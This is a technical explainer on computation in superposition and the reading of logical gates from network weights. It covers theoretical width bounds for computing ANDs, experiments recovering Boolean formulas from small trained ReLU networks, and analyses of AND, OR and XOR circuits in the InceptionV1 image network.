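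The paper gives different widths for different claims, and its abstract does not match Theorem 2:

| Claim | Inputs | Width, ignoring powers of log m |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1: all pairwise ANDs | One coordinate per feature | 1/ε² |
| Theorem 2: all pairwise ANDs | In superposition | √m/ε² |
| Abstract: all pairwise ANDs | In superposition | m^(2/3) |
| Theorem 8: circuits with many layers | In superposition | m^(2/3) s² |

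For a million features, √m is 1,000 and m^(2/3) is 10,000. The abstract's claim is therefore compatible with Theorem 2 but weaker for fixed ε. The exponent 2/3 comes from the circuits of Theorem 8, which need additional layers to correct errors. A corollary about a single layer goes further than Theorem 2 by allowing m to be any fixed power of d.

All these widths are asymptotic, so they describe growth for very large m and leave out constant factors. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With ε = 0.1, dividing by ε² raises this to 2.5 × 10¹², five times as many units as giving every pair its own. The constant factor could raise or lower this figure, so the theorem doesn't determine how many units a layer of realistic size needs.

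*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) derives explicit constants for a related problem. It stores m features along random directions and gives each AND its own threshold unit, so it counts the dimensions of the stored vector rather than the units that read it. If s is small enough compared with m, the required number of dimensions is between 2 and 16 times s ln m. The factor is 16 if the threshold is halfway between one and two features and the expected number of wrong outputs must approach zero. It falls to 8 if all outputs only need to be correct with probability approaching 1. This requirement is easier to meet because errors cluster, so one rare, unlucky draw can produce many wrong outputs and raise the expected number. The best threshold lies above the midpoint, as it did for a single unit with sparse inputs, and reduces the two factors to 4 and 2.

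### Why separable features are not enough

A later layer can compute with an AND only if the AND's readout has a dependable size. In Hänni and colleagues' example, the input is a point (u, v) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The first feature is present when u is positive and the second when v is positive, so both features are separable.

The AND is true for the input (0.001, 1) and false for (−0.001, 1). When a ReLU layer has fixed weights, its output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input, so as these two points move closer together, their readouts do too. The readout therefore can't stay close to 1 everywhere on one side of the boundary and close to 0 everywhere on the other.

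The paper's theorem, mentioned earlier, claims more: that no ReLU layer can make this AND even separable. The example doesn't support that. The readout

ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − ReLU(u − v)

equals the smaller of u and v, which is positive exactly when both features are present. The difficulty is the size of the gap. At (0.001, 1) the readout is only 0.001, and interference of 0.03 from other features would swamp it.

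Bounded error avoids this problem. If two readouts r₁ and r₂ are each within ε of 0 or 1, their sum is within 2ε of the correct total, so ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1) is within 2ε of the correct AND. The error can still double at each layer, so an error of 0.01 could reach 0.64 after six layers, which is too much for a threshold of 1/2 to remove.

### Correction layers

To stop errors from accumulating, Hänni and colleagues place a correction layer after each layer of gates. For a single value, two ReLU units are enough:

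3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

This function is 0 below 1/3 and 1 above 2/3, so it turns 0.1 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. Applying it to each feature separately would take at least one unit per feature, and the layer would lose the benefit of superposition. The correction layer instead rounds sums of features:

1. It assigns each feature to a random set of coordinates, with a random sign of +1 or −1 on each.
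2. Each coordinate adds up the signed readouts of its features. Without errors, the total would be a whole number.
3. A staircase function made of eight ReLU units rounds the total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.
4. The next layer recovers a feature by averaging its coordinates, with the signs taken into account.

Rounding fails if the errors on one coordinate add up to more than 1/3. It also fails if several features on the same coordinate are present and push the total above 2 or below −2. Sparsity makes the second failure rare, and averaging limits its effect.

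The exponent 2/3 comes from the first failure. For small s, each feature uses about √d of the d coordinates, so each coordinate receives about m/√d features. Each readout has an error of about 1/√d. Because the signs are random, the errors partly cancel, and their total is about √(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m/d^(3/4). This total is small only if d is at least of order m^(2/3).

A network of this width can reproduce a Boolean circuit with m gates in each layer by alternating gate layers and correction layers, using twice as many layers as the circuit. This works on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most s features are present at every step. That condition rules out circuits that negate many sparse features, since the negation of a rare feature is almost always true.

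Shi and colleagues describe their argument for deep circuits as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Another proof in the appendix is partly bullet points, one of which is a reminder to check whether a bound is correct. The rounding mechanism is easy to verify, but the exact width is less certain than it would be with a full proof.

### Computing a chosen list

A network rarely needs the AND of every pair of features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) examines how large a single architecture must be to compute any list of m′ chosen ANDs with suitable weights, where each AND has its own position in the output.

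Their lower bound comes from counting. Networks that compute lists of ANDs differing in content or order need different weights. A set of m′ ANDs has m′! possible orders, so most of them take at least log₂(m′!) bits to specify, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. For a million ANDs, that is about 18.5 million bits. A layer of n units that receives n inputs has n² weights, so with one layer and one bit per weight, n would have to be at least 4,300. In general, with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, the width must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). A network of width n can therefore compute at most about n²/log n chosen ANDs.

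The argument applies to any activation function, and it still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs, provided that share is below one half. Adler and Shavit measure the share on a set of inputs that each make one listed AND true. If they measured it on all inputs with two features present, a network that always outputs zero would be correct most of the time when the list is short.

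Adler and Shavit also construct a network that almost reaches the bound. It computes the list exactly with a fixed number of layers and order √m′ log m′ units per layer, provided that at most two features are present. Hänni and colleagues give each feature a random set of units and reuse that set for every pair that includes the feature. Adler and Shavit mostly give each AND its own random set, which they call an output channel, and connect only the AND's two features to that set.

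For example, let "1 AND 2" use units A, B and C, and let "3 AND 4" use C, D and E. All weights are 1 and all biases are −1. If features 1 and 2 are present, A, B and C output 1, and the average for "1 AND 2" is 1. If features 1 and 3 are present, only the shared unit C outputs 1, so both averages are 1/3. A later threshold sets them to 0.

Output channels overlap too much when one feature appears in many ANDs, because that feature then connects to a large share of the units. Adler and Shavit call a feature heavy if it appears in more than m′^(1/4) ANDs, which is about 32 when there are a million ANDs. For pairs of heavy features, they use reusable input codes instead, which is closer to Hänni and colleagues' design. For pairs of one heavy and one light feature, they use a third method, which includes a gate that detects when two heavy features are both present.

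Allowing v features to be present multiplies the width by a factor of order v2ᵛ log m. For v = 10, v2ᵛ alone is 10,240. Some limit on v is probably unavoidable, because without one, a single layer with substantially fewer than m′/log m′ units would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to search for perpendicular vectors.

Both papers construct the weights directly, and neither proves that training finds them. However, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a shared code in a trained network that computes 100 functions with 50 units.

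### Why storing features is cheaper than computing them

A layer can store m′ features using on the order of log m′ dimensions if only a few are present at a time. Its activations only have to identify which features are present on the current input. With a million features and exactly two present, there are about 5 × 10¹¹ possibilities, which take 39 bits to distinguish. The weights that compute a list of a million ANDs must specify the whole list, which takes the 18.5 million bits calculated above. Sparsity reduces the bits needed in the activations but not in the weights, because the weights must work for every listed pair, even if only one occurs on a given input.

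A follow-up by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extends the idea from gates to small neural networks packed into a larger one. How many fit depends on their total parameter count, not their number of units. Apollo Research later corrected some of the mathematics, but the main conclusion changed little.

### Two bounds for two questions

The two papers appear to conflict. For a million features, if m′ is the number of pairs, about 5 × 10¹¹, then √(m′ log₂ m′) is about 4.4 million units, while Hänni and colleagues' √m is 1,000.

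The lower bound, however, applies to an architecture that must handle many different lists of pairs. Computing all pairs is a single task, because if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, only one list contains every pair, and specifying it takes no bits. Hänni and colleagues' layer makes every AND available, and the readouts, which they do not count towards the width, select which ones to use. A network that passes a million chosen ANDs to its next layer has to store that choice in its weights, so the lower bound applies again.

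Approximate readouts do not explain the difference. As Shi and colleagues note, any readout with an error below 1/2 becomes exact after a threshold.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that random weights can make all the pairwise ANDs readable, so being able to read an AND from a layer of a trained network is weak evidence that the network uses it. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to ANDs that the network itself selects and outputs.

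## Recovering a logical formula from the weights of a small trained network

Adler and Shavit built their network by hand, so it remained an open question whether ordinary training would produce anything similar. To find out, Adler and colleagues trained small networks on randomly chosen logical formulas, so that they knew the correct formulas in advance, and then tried to recover them from the weights.

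### The network and its task

The network in the main example has 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU units with biases, and one output unit without a bias. The output unit computes a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, and a sigmoid function turns this sum into a probability that the formula is true. The probability is above one half only when the sum is positive.

The formula is an OR of eight ANDs, each of which is called a clause:

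(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or (x₂ and x₆) or (x₀ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₁₂) or (x₇ and x₁₅) or (x₈ and x₁₀) or (x₁ and x₁₄)

Every variable appears in exactly one clause. There are 2,027,025 ways to divide 16 variables into pairs, so a random guess is very unlikely to be right. The training set held 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six variables true, and the formula was true for about half of them. Training made 2,000 passes over this set with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

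### Reading the weights

The first layer's weights form a table with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input. In its raw form, the table reveals little except that unit 2 plays almost no part. Adler and colleagues made it readable in four steps:

1. They sorted the columns by clause, so that the columns for x₃ and x₁₁ stood side by side, and so on. In many rows, though not all, neighbouring weights now matched.
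2. They separated the rows by the sign of the unit's output weight. In the rows with a positive output weight, the two columns of every clause were almost identical. In the other rows, the two weights of a clause tended to have opposite signs.
3. They checked the biases. Every unit with a positive output weight had a clearly negative bias, as an AND requires.
4. For each clause, they listed the units that had a positive output weight and positive weights on both of the clause's inputs.

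The fourth step gives lists such as these:

| Clause | Units that its two inputs share |
|---|---|
| x₃ and x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ and x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ and x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Adler and colleagues call each list a code and the scheme *feature channel coding*. Each unit in the set computes a soft AND of the clause's two inputs, as in the output channels of the hand-built network. The output unit computes the OR by adding up the results. Two satisfied clauses produce a larger total than one, but this doesn't matter because the total only has to be positive.

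A separate experiment supports this interpretation of the biases. Adler and colleagues trained ten networks on formulas like this one and ten on a plain OR of all 16 variables. Among units with positive output weights, the average bias was −0.61 in the first ten networks and 0.008 in the OR networks.

### False alarms and the units that cancel them

Unit 4 belongs to the codes of four clauses: "x₃ and x₁₁", "x₀ and x₄", "x₇ and x₁₅" and "x₁ and x₁₄". It therefore responds about as strongly when x₃ and x₄ are true as when x₃ and x₁₁ are, although x₃ and x₄ belong to different clauses. Unit 4 alone is not enough to determine whether the formula is true.

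The other units resolve most of the ambiguity, because x₃ and x₁₁ share six units, whereas x₃ and x₄ share only units 0 and 4. Unit 3 resolves the rest. Its weights on x₃ and x₄ are both positive, so it responds strongly when both are true, and its negative output weight lowers the total. It responds much less to x₃ and x₁₁ because its weights on them have opposite signs.

Round numbers show the effect. Suppose that the units in a code have weights of 1, a bias of −1 and an output weight of 1. Suppose also that unit 3 has weights of 1, 1 and −1 on x₃, x₄ and x₁₁, no bias, and an output weight of −2. Ignoring the other units:

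| True inputs | Code units | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁₁ | 6 units output 1 each | 0 | 6 | true |
| x₃, x₄ | 2 units output 1 each | 2 | 2 − 4 = −2 | false |

Adler and colleagues call units with positive output weights *positive witnesses*, because their activity is evidence that the formula is true, and units with negative output weights *negative witnesses*. They describe the negative witnesses as essentially computing XOR, which takes two units with opposite signs for each pair.

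This network needs negative witnesses. ReLU outputs are never negative and the output unit has no bias, so with positive witnesses alone the total could never fall below zero, or the probability below one half.

With 16 units and eight clauses, the network could have used a simpler solution in which each clause had its own unit. Training still produced overlapping codes, so the units are polysemantic. Adler and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping solution because there are many more of them, but they have not proved this.

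### Recovering the formula without knowing it

Sorting the columns by clause requires knowing the clauses already. To recover an unknown formula, Adler and colleagues used a simple procedure:

1. Replace every first-layer weight by its absolute value.
2. For each column, find the other column with which it correlates most strongly.
3. Take the two corresponding inputs to be partners in a clause.

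Taking absolute values helps because partners have similar weights in the positive witnesses and roughly opposite weights in the negative ones. Without the signs, both kinds of unit indicate the same partner. The procedure handles each column separately, so its matches can be inconsistent. For example, it can match x₃ with x₁₁ but x₁₁ with some other input.

Adler and colleagues tested the recovery procedure on networks and training sets of several sizes, using ten random formulas for each combination. When the training set was large enough, the procedure almost always recovered the entire formula. It worked nearly perfectly where the trained network made few errors on new inputs. It worked less well where the network had not learned the task, as expected, since such a network need not contain the formula.

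The procedure ignores signs, biases and output weights, so it finds which inputs belong together but not which gate joins them. The experimenter must already know that the formula is an OR of two-input ANDs.

A second task shows how much of a network's behaviour such codes capture. Adler and colleagues trained networks with 128 inputs and 128 hidden units to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains four ones in a row. In one of these networks they listed, for each possible position, the positive witnesses with positive weights on its four inputs. There were about 13 per position, all with negative biases. They then wrote a decoder that looks only at those units' activity, and compared it with the full network over 50 training runs:

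| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Decoder using the codes | 6.8% | 7.7% |

The decoder also identified the exact positions of the four ones in 83% of cases, although the network was trained only to output yes or no. The codes therefore contain most of the information needed for the answer, but leaving out the negative witnesses raises the error rates by a factor of roughly five to ten.

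### Running out of room for codes

Almost any reasonable code works when clauses have two inputs and the network has spare units. Adler and colleagues therefore tested ANDs of four variables to find out where the scheme fails. Their networks had 32 inputs, an output bias, and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units. The formulas had between 2 and 64 clauses, with ten random formulas at each setting. Half of the training inputs satisfied a clause. The other half were near misses, in which one clause had only three of its four variables true.

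For all three sizes, training error began to rise when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden units. Adler and colleagues explain this by counting coding units, which are positive witnesses with positive weights on all four inputs of a clause. With four clauses and 64 hidden units, each clause had about 14 coding units. If the signs of the weights were random, each clause would have about 2, because about 32 of the units are positive witnesses and all four weights would be positive in one of every 16.

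The supply of coding units is limited because about half of a positive witness's weights have to be negative. If all of them were positive, the unit could not distinguish four true inputs in one clause from four true inputs in different clauses. With j hidden units and ℓ inputs, the positive witnesses have about jℓ/4 positive weights between them. Each coding unit uses four of these for its clause, so k clauses can have an average of about

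jℓ/(16k)

coding units each. In these experiments ℓ is 32, so the average is 2j/k, which falls to 2 when there are as many clauses as hidden units. In the trained networks, error appeared once the average fell to somewhere between 1.5 and 2. It also rose closely in step with the number of clauses that had no coding unit at all.

The match between clauses and units is therefore not a general rule. By the same formula, a network with 64 inputs should handle twice as many clauses as units, but these experiments all used 32 inputs. The formula is also only an estimate, because it assumes that different clauses rarely use the same positive weight. With 64 clauses, each input appears in eight of them on average, and the formula then allows no more coding units than random signs would provide.

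Adler and colleagues say that these networks do not really compute in superposition, because error starts at about the point where the clauses outnumber the units. The networks use overlapping codes but do not achieve the savings that the theoretical constructions would allow. Networks with several outputs had a similar limit. With 32 hidden units and eight clauses per output, a network with two outputs got both right on 97% of test inputs, and one with three outputs got all three right on 95%. With four outputs, and so 32 clauses, the error rate was around one third.

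The negative witnesses also change when clauses have four inputs. One common pattern has a positive weight on one input and negative weights on the other three, for example 2, −1, −1 and −1 with a bias of 1:

| True inputs in the clause | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 | 0 |
| The first and two others | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| The last three only | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |

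The unit detects every near miss in which the first input is true. A second unit, with its positive weight on a different input, detects the one in which the first input is false.

These units were essential. In networks with 32 hidden units and four clauses, the positive codes had settled after two passes over the training data, but the error was still around 55%. The error disappeared only after many of the negative witnesses had switched from a cruder pattern, with two positive and two negative weights, to the one in the table. A search for AND units alone would have found them in place well before the network worked.

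A clause can also contain a negated variable. One network was trained on two such clauses, one of which was "x₈ and x₁₇ and x₂₀ and not x₂₈". Its units 1, 3, 4 and 6 had positive weights on the first three variables and a negative weight on x₂₈. The network output 0.9999 when the first three variables and one unrelated variable were true, and 0.0015 when x₂₈ was true instead of the unrelated variable.

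### An AND of ORs that the network learned in another form

Adler and colleagues also trained networks on the reverse arrangement, an AND of eight two-variable ORs:

(x₃ or x₁₁) and (x₉ or x₁₂) and (x₂ or x₈) and …

Most hidden units had negative output weights, negative weights on both inputs of a clause, and usually a positive bias. Such a unit has the form ReLU(b − x₃ − x₁₁), which is a NOR gate, so it is active when its clause is false. The researchers had expected OR units in the hidden layer and an AND at the output. In the trained network, the output unit gives "false" if any of the NOR units is active strongly enough. Otherwise, small positive contributions from the other units make the answer "true".

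The network had learned an equivalent formula:

not [(not x₃ and not x₁₁) or (not x₉ and not x₁₂) or (not x₂ and not x₈) or …]

De Morgan's laws, two rules of logic, turn one version into the other. Under these rules, "a or b" is the same as "not (not a and not b)", and "a and b" is the same as "not (not a or not b)".

The expected solution would have failed because OR units overshoot. If all eight clauses are satisfied by one variable each, eight OR units with weights of 1 and a bias of 0 add up to 8. If seven clauses are satisfied by both variables and the eighth fails, they add up to 14. The output unit would have to output true for 8 and false for 14, which is impossible with a single threshold and equal positive output weights. NOR units avoid this problem because they don't overshoot.

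Reading the weights can therefore recover the right function in an unexpected form. Someone who searched this network for OR units with positive output weights would find almost none and might conclude that it had not learned the formula.

### A trained layer that makes every AND available

In all these experiments the network learned a particular list of clauses. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the other task from the theory, making the AND of every pair of inputs available to a readout. The standard set-up had 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time, 1,000 hidden units, and a trainable readout for each of the 4,950 pairs. Because most pairs have neither member on in a given example, Newgas weighted the errors so that pairs with zero, one and two members on counted equally.

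In Hänni and colleagues' sparse design for this task, every weight is 1 or 0. The trained units also had only two weight values, but neither was zero, so every unit responded to every input. Typically, about three quarters of a unit's weights were 0.1 and the rest were −0.25. The two values were arranged in no discernible pattern.

For any pair of inputs, the units fall into four groups according to their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs present, their outputs are:

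| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Share of units | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B: 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| D: −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A − B − C + D) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout computes AND by adding groups A and D and subtracting the other two. None of the four groups computes AND on its own. Group A is positive on every row, and group D is positive only when both inputs are absent. A different combination of the same groups gives XOR, so the gate depends on the readout. In Hänni and colleagues' design, by contrast, a unit connected to both inputs already acts as an AND unit when no other input is present.

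The third active input adds noise to every unit, and the readout reduces this noise by averaging over the whole layer. Newgas argues that training tends to produce dense weights because each AND can then be read from many more units, even though each unit is noisier than in the sparse design. Newgas estimates that the variance of a dense readout is of order s²/d for s active inputs and d units, and that the dense design does better if s grows more slowly than √d/log² m, where m is the number of inputs. These estimates depend on approximations that Newgas did not prove.

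At the standard size of 100 inputs and 1,000 units, the sparse and dense designs are more alike than their names suggest. The formula for the sparse design, log² m/√d, gives a density of 67% if the logarithm is natural, which leaves the negative weights as the main difference. At 10,000 units the formula gives 21%, but Newgas still found the dense pattern.

Much of the result does not depend on training the first layer. When Newgas fixed that layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights emerged, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. The solution requires sparse inputs. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on, training tended towards cruder solutions, especially in narrow layers. One of them computed "x₁ and x₂" as roughly 0.4(x₁ + x₂), which is a scaled sum rather than a logical operation.

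### A good loss for the wrong reason

Another small model shows why the weights need checking even when a network performs well, because its low loss was compatible with two mechanisms that only experiments could tell apart. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a network with 50 ReLU units that had to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Its loss was lower than 50 units could achieve by handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest, so the units seemed to be each helping to compute several outputs. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the architecture, which mixed a little of the other inputs into each target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the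 task without the mixing, but penalised the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones. This network did share its units between inputs, using five to seven for each. To test this, they moved the activity that one input produced onto the units of another, and the network's strongest output switched to the second input in every case.

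### From small networks to large ones

A network with 16 binary inputs has only 65,536 possible input combinations, so anyone can compare it with a proposed formula on every row of the truth table. Small networks are attractive for this kind of work mainly because this comparison clearly shows when a method for reading weights has failed.

Small size also makes some results look stronger than they are. Only 14,876 inputs to the first network have between two and six true variables, and the 30,000 training examples probably include more than half of them. Low error on new examples from the same source is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the formula rather than many separate cases. It is also no evidence of how the network handles inputs outside that range. For example, the formula is false when one variable from each of the eight pairs is true, but training never included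 an input with eight true variables.

The networks of Adler and colleagues are also shallow, and deeper logic may be much harder to learn. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) reports an attempt to use gradient descent to learn random logic circuits with several layers. Test accuracy showed no sign of reaching 100%, although by the paper's estimate just over 128 examples contain enough information to reconstruct the circuit. If training doesn't find the circuit, the weights don't contain a correct formula to recover.

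The greatest difference from a large network is that each column of the first layer's weights belongs to a known variable. Features in a large network usually lie along directions that nobody knows in advance. Adler and colleagues reproduced a mild version of this problem by passing the inputs through a fixed mixing matrix before the first layer. The trained weights then looked random, and the largest weights in a row no longer showed which variables mattered to the unit. Multiplying the weights by the mixing matrix made the codes visible again.

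That repair works because the matrix is known and no activation function comes between it and the weights. Deeper in a network, one layer's features pass through a bias and a ReLU before reaching the next. Adler and colleagues propose working upwards one layer at a time, using the codes found in each layer to interpret the weights of the next, but they do not yet have a method for that step. They suggest that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to find feature directions in activations, could supply the missing directions. The formula would then depend on the autoencoder as well as the weights, and any error in the directions would carry over into it.

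## Reading AND and OR units in image networks

The inputs to a hidden unit in a large image network are unlabeled, but researchers can often work out what an input detects from the images that activate it. They can then apply the arithmetic of a single gate to the unit. Most of the well-known examples come from a group at OpenAI that studied InceptionV1 in 2020 and 2021.

### From weights to a gate

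If someone has already identified a unit's inputs, reading the unit takes four steps:

1. Write down the feature that each input detects.
2. List the largest positive and negative weights.
3. Multiply each weight by the strength its feature usually has when present. The product is the feature's typical contribution.
4. For every combination of features, add up the contributions and the bias. The unit is active for the combinations with a positive total.

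The third step matters because features inside a network have no common scale. Here is a car unit with a bias of −2.5, in which all the numbers are invented:

| Feature | Weight | Typical strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Wheels | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Car body | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Dog head | −0.6 | 3 | −1.8 |

Wheels have the largest weight, but windows contribute the most. Without a dog head, the eight combinations of car features give these totals:

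| Features present | Contributions | With the bias | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2.5 | no |
| Windows | 2.0 | −0.5 | no |
| Wheels | 1.8 | −0.7 | no |
| Body | 1.5 | −1.0 | no |
| Windows, wheels | 3.8 | 1.3 | yes |
| Windows, body | 3.5 | 1.0 | yes |
| Wheels, body | 3.3 | 0.8 | yes |
| All three | 5.3 | 2.8 | yes |

This unit has three large positive weights and a negative bias. Without a dog head in the image, it is active when at least two of the three car features are present. It would need a bias of −3.8 or lower to compute AND. A dog head lowers every total by 1.8, so the unit is then active only when all three car features are present.

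The result holds only for features of typical strength. For example, the window feature at 1.3 times its usual strength contributes 2.6 and activates the unit on its own.

The inputs missing from the list can also change the gate. A real unit may have hundreds of them, each with a small weight. If they contribute −1.5 in total on a typical image, no pair of car features can activate the unit any more, so it is an AND. If they contribute +1.2, any one feature is enough, so it is an OR. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) say they generally looked at the largest weights and did not know how much the many small ones matter. Adding the average contribution of the omitted inputs to the bias corrects only part of this error, because their contribution varies from image to image.

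### Where a feature appears

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each unit receives input from a small patch of the previous layer, and the network applies the same weights and bias to every patch of the image. Within the patch, each input feature has a separate weight for each position. For example, 25 weights in a 5 × 5 grid connect one early curve detector to a later one. If xᵢ(p) is the strength of feature i at position p, the pre-activation is

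z = Σ wᵢ(p) xᵢ(p) + b

where the sum runs over all features and positions. A unit can therefore detect a *spatial conjunction*, which is a set of features in a particular arrangement.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that windows have a weight of 1 in the top half of the patch and −1 in the bottom half. Wheels have the opposite weights, and the bias is −1.5:

| Patch | Pre-activation | Output |
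|---|---|---|
| A window above a wheel | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A wheel above a window | −1 − 1 − 1.5 = −3.5 | 0 |
| A window at the top, no wheel | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Three windows at the top, no wheel | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last row shows an error that convolution makes possible. The unit adds up contributions from every position, so a repeated feature can make up for a missing one. A row of windows on a building would activate this unit more strongly than the car does.

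Olah and colleagues found a car unit in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer of InceptionV1. Its inputs include features for windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. Voss and colleagues generated an image for each position in a car unit's weights, matching all of the weights at that position. The resulting grid showed windows above wheels. They warn that such a grid can't represent a position that responds to several very different things.

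*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes another example, left-right mirrored units that respond to a person beside an animal. Human features excite one side of each unit and inhibit the other, while other features, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse.

A description such as "windows above wheels" gives the spatial arrangement of a unit's input features, but not whether the unit computes AND or OR over them. With one bias, the unit activates only when both features are present. With another, wheels in the right place are enough to activate it, and windows only make the response stronger.

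The car feature also becomes harder to follow after mixed4c. The next layer has no separate car unit and represents the feature in superposition, across several units that mainly detect dogs. Someone reading a car-related gate in a later layer would find dog detectors among its inputs and could easily misread the gate.

### Uniting cases

The simplest OR-like circuit in InceptionV1 begins in its first layer. Many units there are Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle and position, with a particular side dark. They almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. If one filter's weighted sum is g, its partner's is −g, and with biases of 0 at most one of the two can be active. In the next layer, a *complex Gabor* unit has positive weights on both:

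ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) = |g|

The unit therefore responds to the edge whichever side is dark. This OR doesn't overshoot, because the two cases exclude each other. But complex Gabor units also combine filters with slightly different angles, and several of those can be active at once. The patches in their layer cover a single position, so each unit has only one weight per input feature and the OR involves no spatial arrangement.

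InceptionV1, whose training images include about a hundred kinds of dog, does something similar with dog heads. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and later units respond to heads facing either way. They call this pattern *unioning over cases* and say that the mutual inhibition gives it some XOR-like properties.

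How XOR-like it is depends on the strength of the inhibition. Let L and R be 1 when there is evidence for a left-facing or right-facing head, and let each pathway inhibit the other with a weight of −c. The combined output is

ReLU(L − cR) + ReLU(R − cL)

| Inhibition c | Neither | Left only | Right only | Both | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Plain sum |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Exact OR |
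| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | XOR |

The three circuits differ only when there is evidence for both directions, so a diagram with the right connections and signs does not distinguish them. A single dog can provide such evidence, because eyes and fur support both directions to some extent. A left-facing head might give L = 1 and R = 0.6. With c = 1, the left pathway outputs 0.4 and the right one 0.

The "head with neck" units also depend on position, responding to a head only on the correct side of the neck. In the final union, the regions that excite the unit extend from its centre in a different direction for each orientation, so both snouts end up at the same point. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced this circuit, because a unit that ignored position and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been much simpler. They also note that some features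 of heads reach the later units without passing through either pathway.

*Zoom In* gives no truth tables for its AND, OR and XOR circuits. Judging by its examples, AND means that a unit combines parts in an arrangement, OR means that it unites alternative cases, and XOR means that the cases also inhibit each other. These terms describe wiring patterns, each compatible with more than one truth table.

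The signs of the weights are more informative for a black-and-white detector in layer mixed3a. Almost all of its large weights are negative and connect to colour features, so it roughly computes "none of these colours", a NOR. A positive bias or other, smaller weights must activate it.

### When a union disappears from the weights

Some units detect object boundaries from changes in fine detail, because a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. They respond to a change in either direction. In a simplified version, f and h are the amounts of fine detail on the left and right. One earlier unit computes ReLU(f − h), another computes ReLU(h − f), and the boundary unit adds them.

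A common shortcut for reading across two layers is to multiply their weights together and ignore the ReLU between them. In this example, the shortcut gives both f and h a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, which wrongly suggests that fine detail has no effect on the boundary unit. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in a real boundary detector. Units two layers back strongly influenced the intermediate detectors, but this influence mostly canceled out in the multiplied weights.

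*Zoom In* uses the same shortcut. Many of its units, including the curve detectors, are in branches where a narrow layer compresses the input before the larger convolution, and the published weights are the product of the two layers' weights. Comparing a sum of contributions with a single bias only approximates how these units behave, because the narrow layer has its own ReLU.

### Did the researchers test the gates?

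Olah and colleagues relied heavily on *feature visualisations* and on the photographs that activate a unit most. A feature visualisation is an image that a computer optimises to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

A unit's ideal image and the photographs that activate it most strongly can show which features excite it, but not how many it needs, so they don't show which gate it computes. The bias adds the same constant to the pre-activation for every image, so changing it does not change which image scores highest. The invented car unit would have the same ideal image whether it computed AND, 2-of-3 or OR, and the same strongest photographs provided it is active on them. Photographs of wheels without windows would be more useful, even if they barely activate the unit.

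Feature visualisations can also be unlike any natural input. *VITAL* (2025) compares visualisations of five dog classes with photographs, using a two-dimensional map of activations in the network's penultimate layer. The photographs form five clusters, but the visualisations from Fourier-based methods all fall at a single point away from those clusters.

For the car and dog-head circuits, *Zoom In* reports neither biases nor responses with individual parts missing. It infers the logic from weights and pictures, and leaves testing it by editing the dog-head weights to a future article. Olah reported one such edit in a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. Without the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified animals facing right, though the talk gives no error rates. The result supports the claim that the two directions have separate pathways, but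 it doesn't show whether the network combines them with a sum, an OR or an XOR, because an animal facing right presents only one of the two directions.

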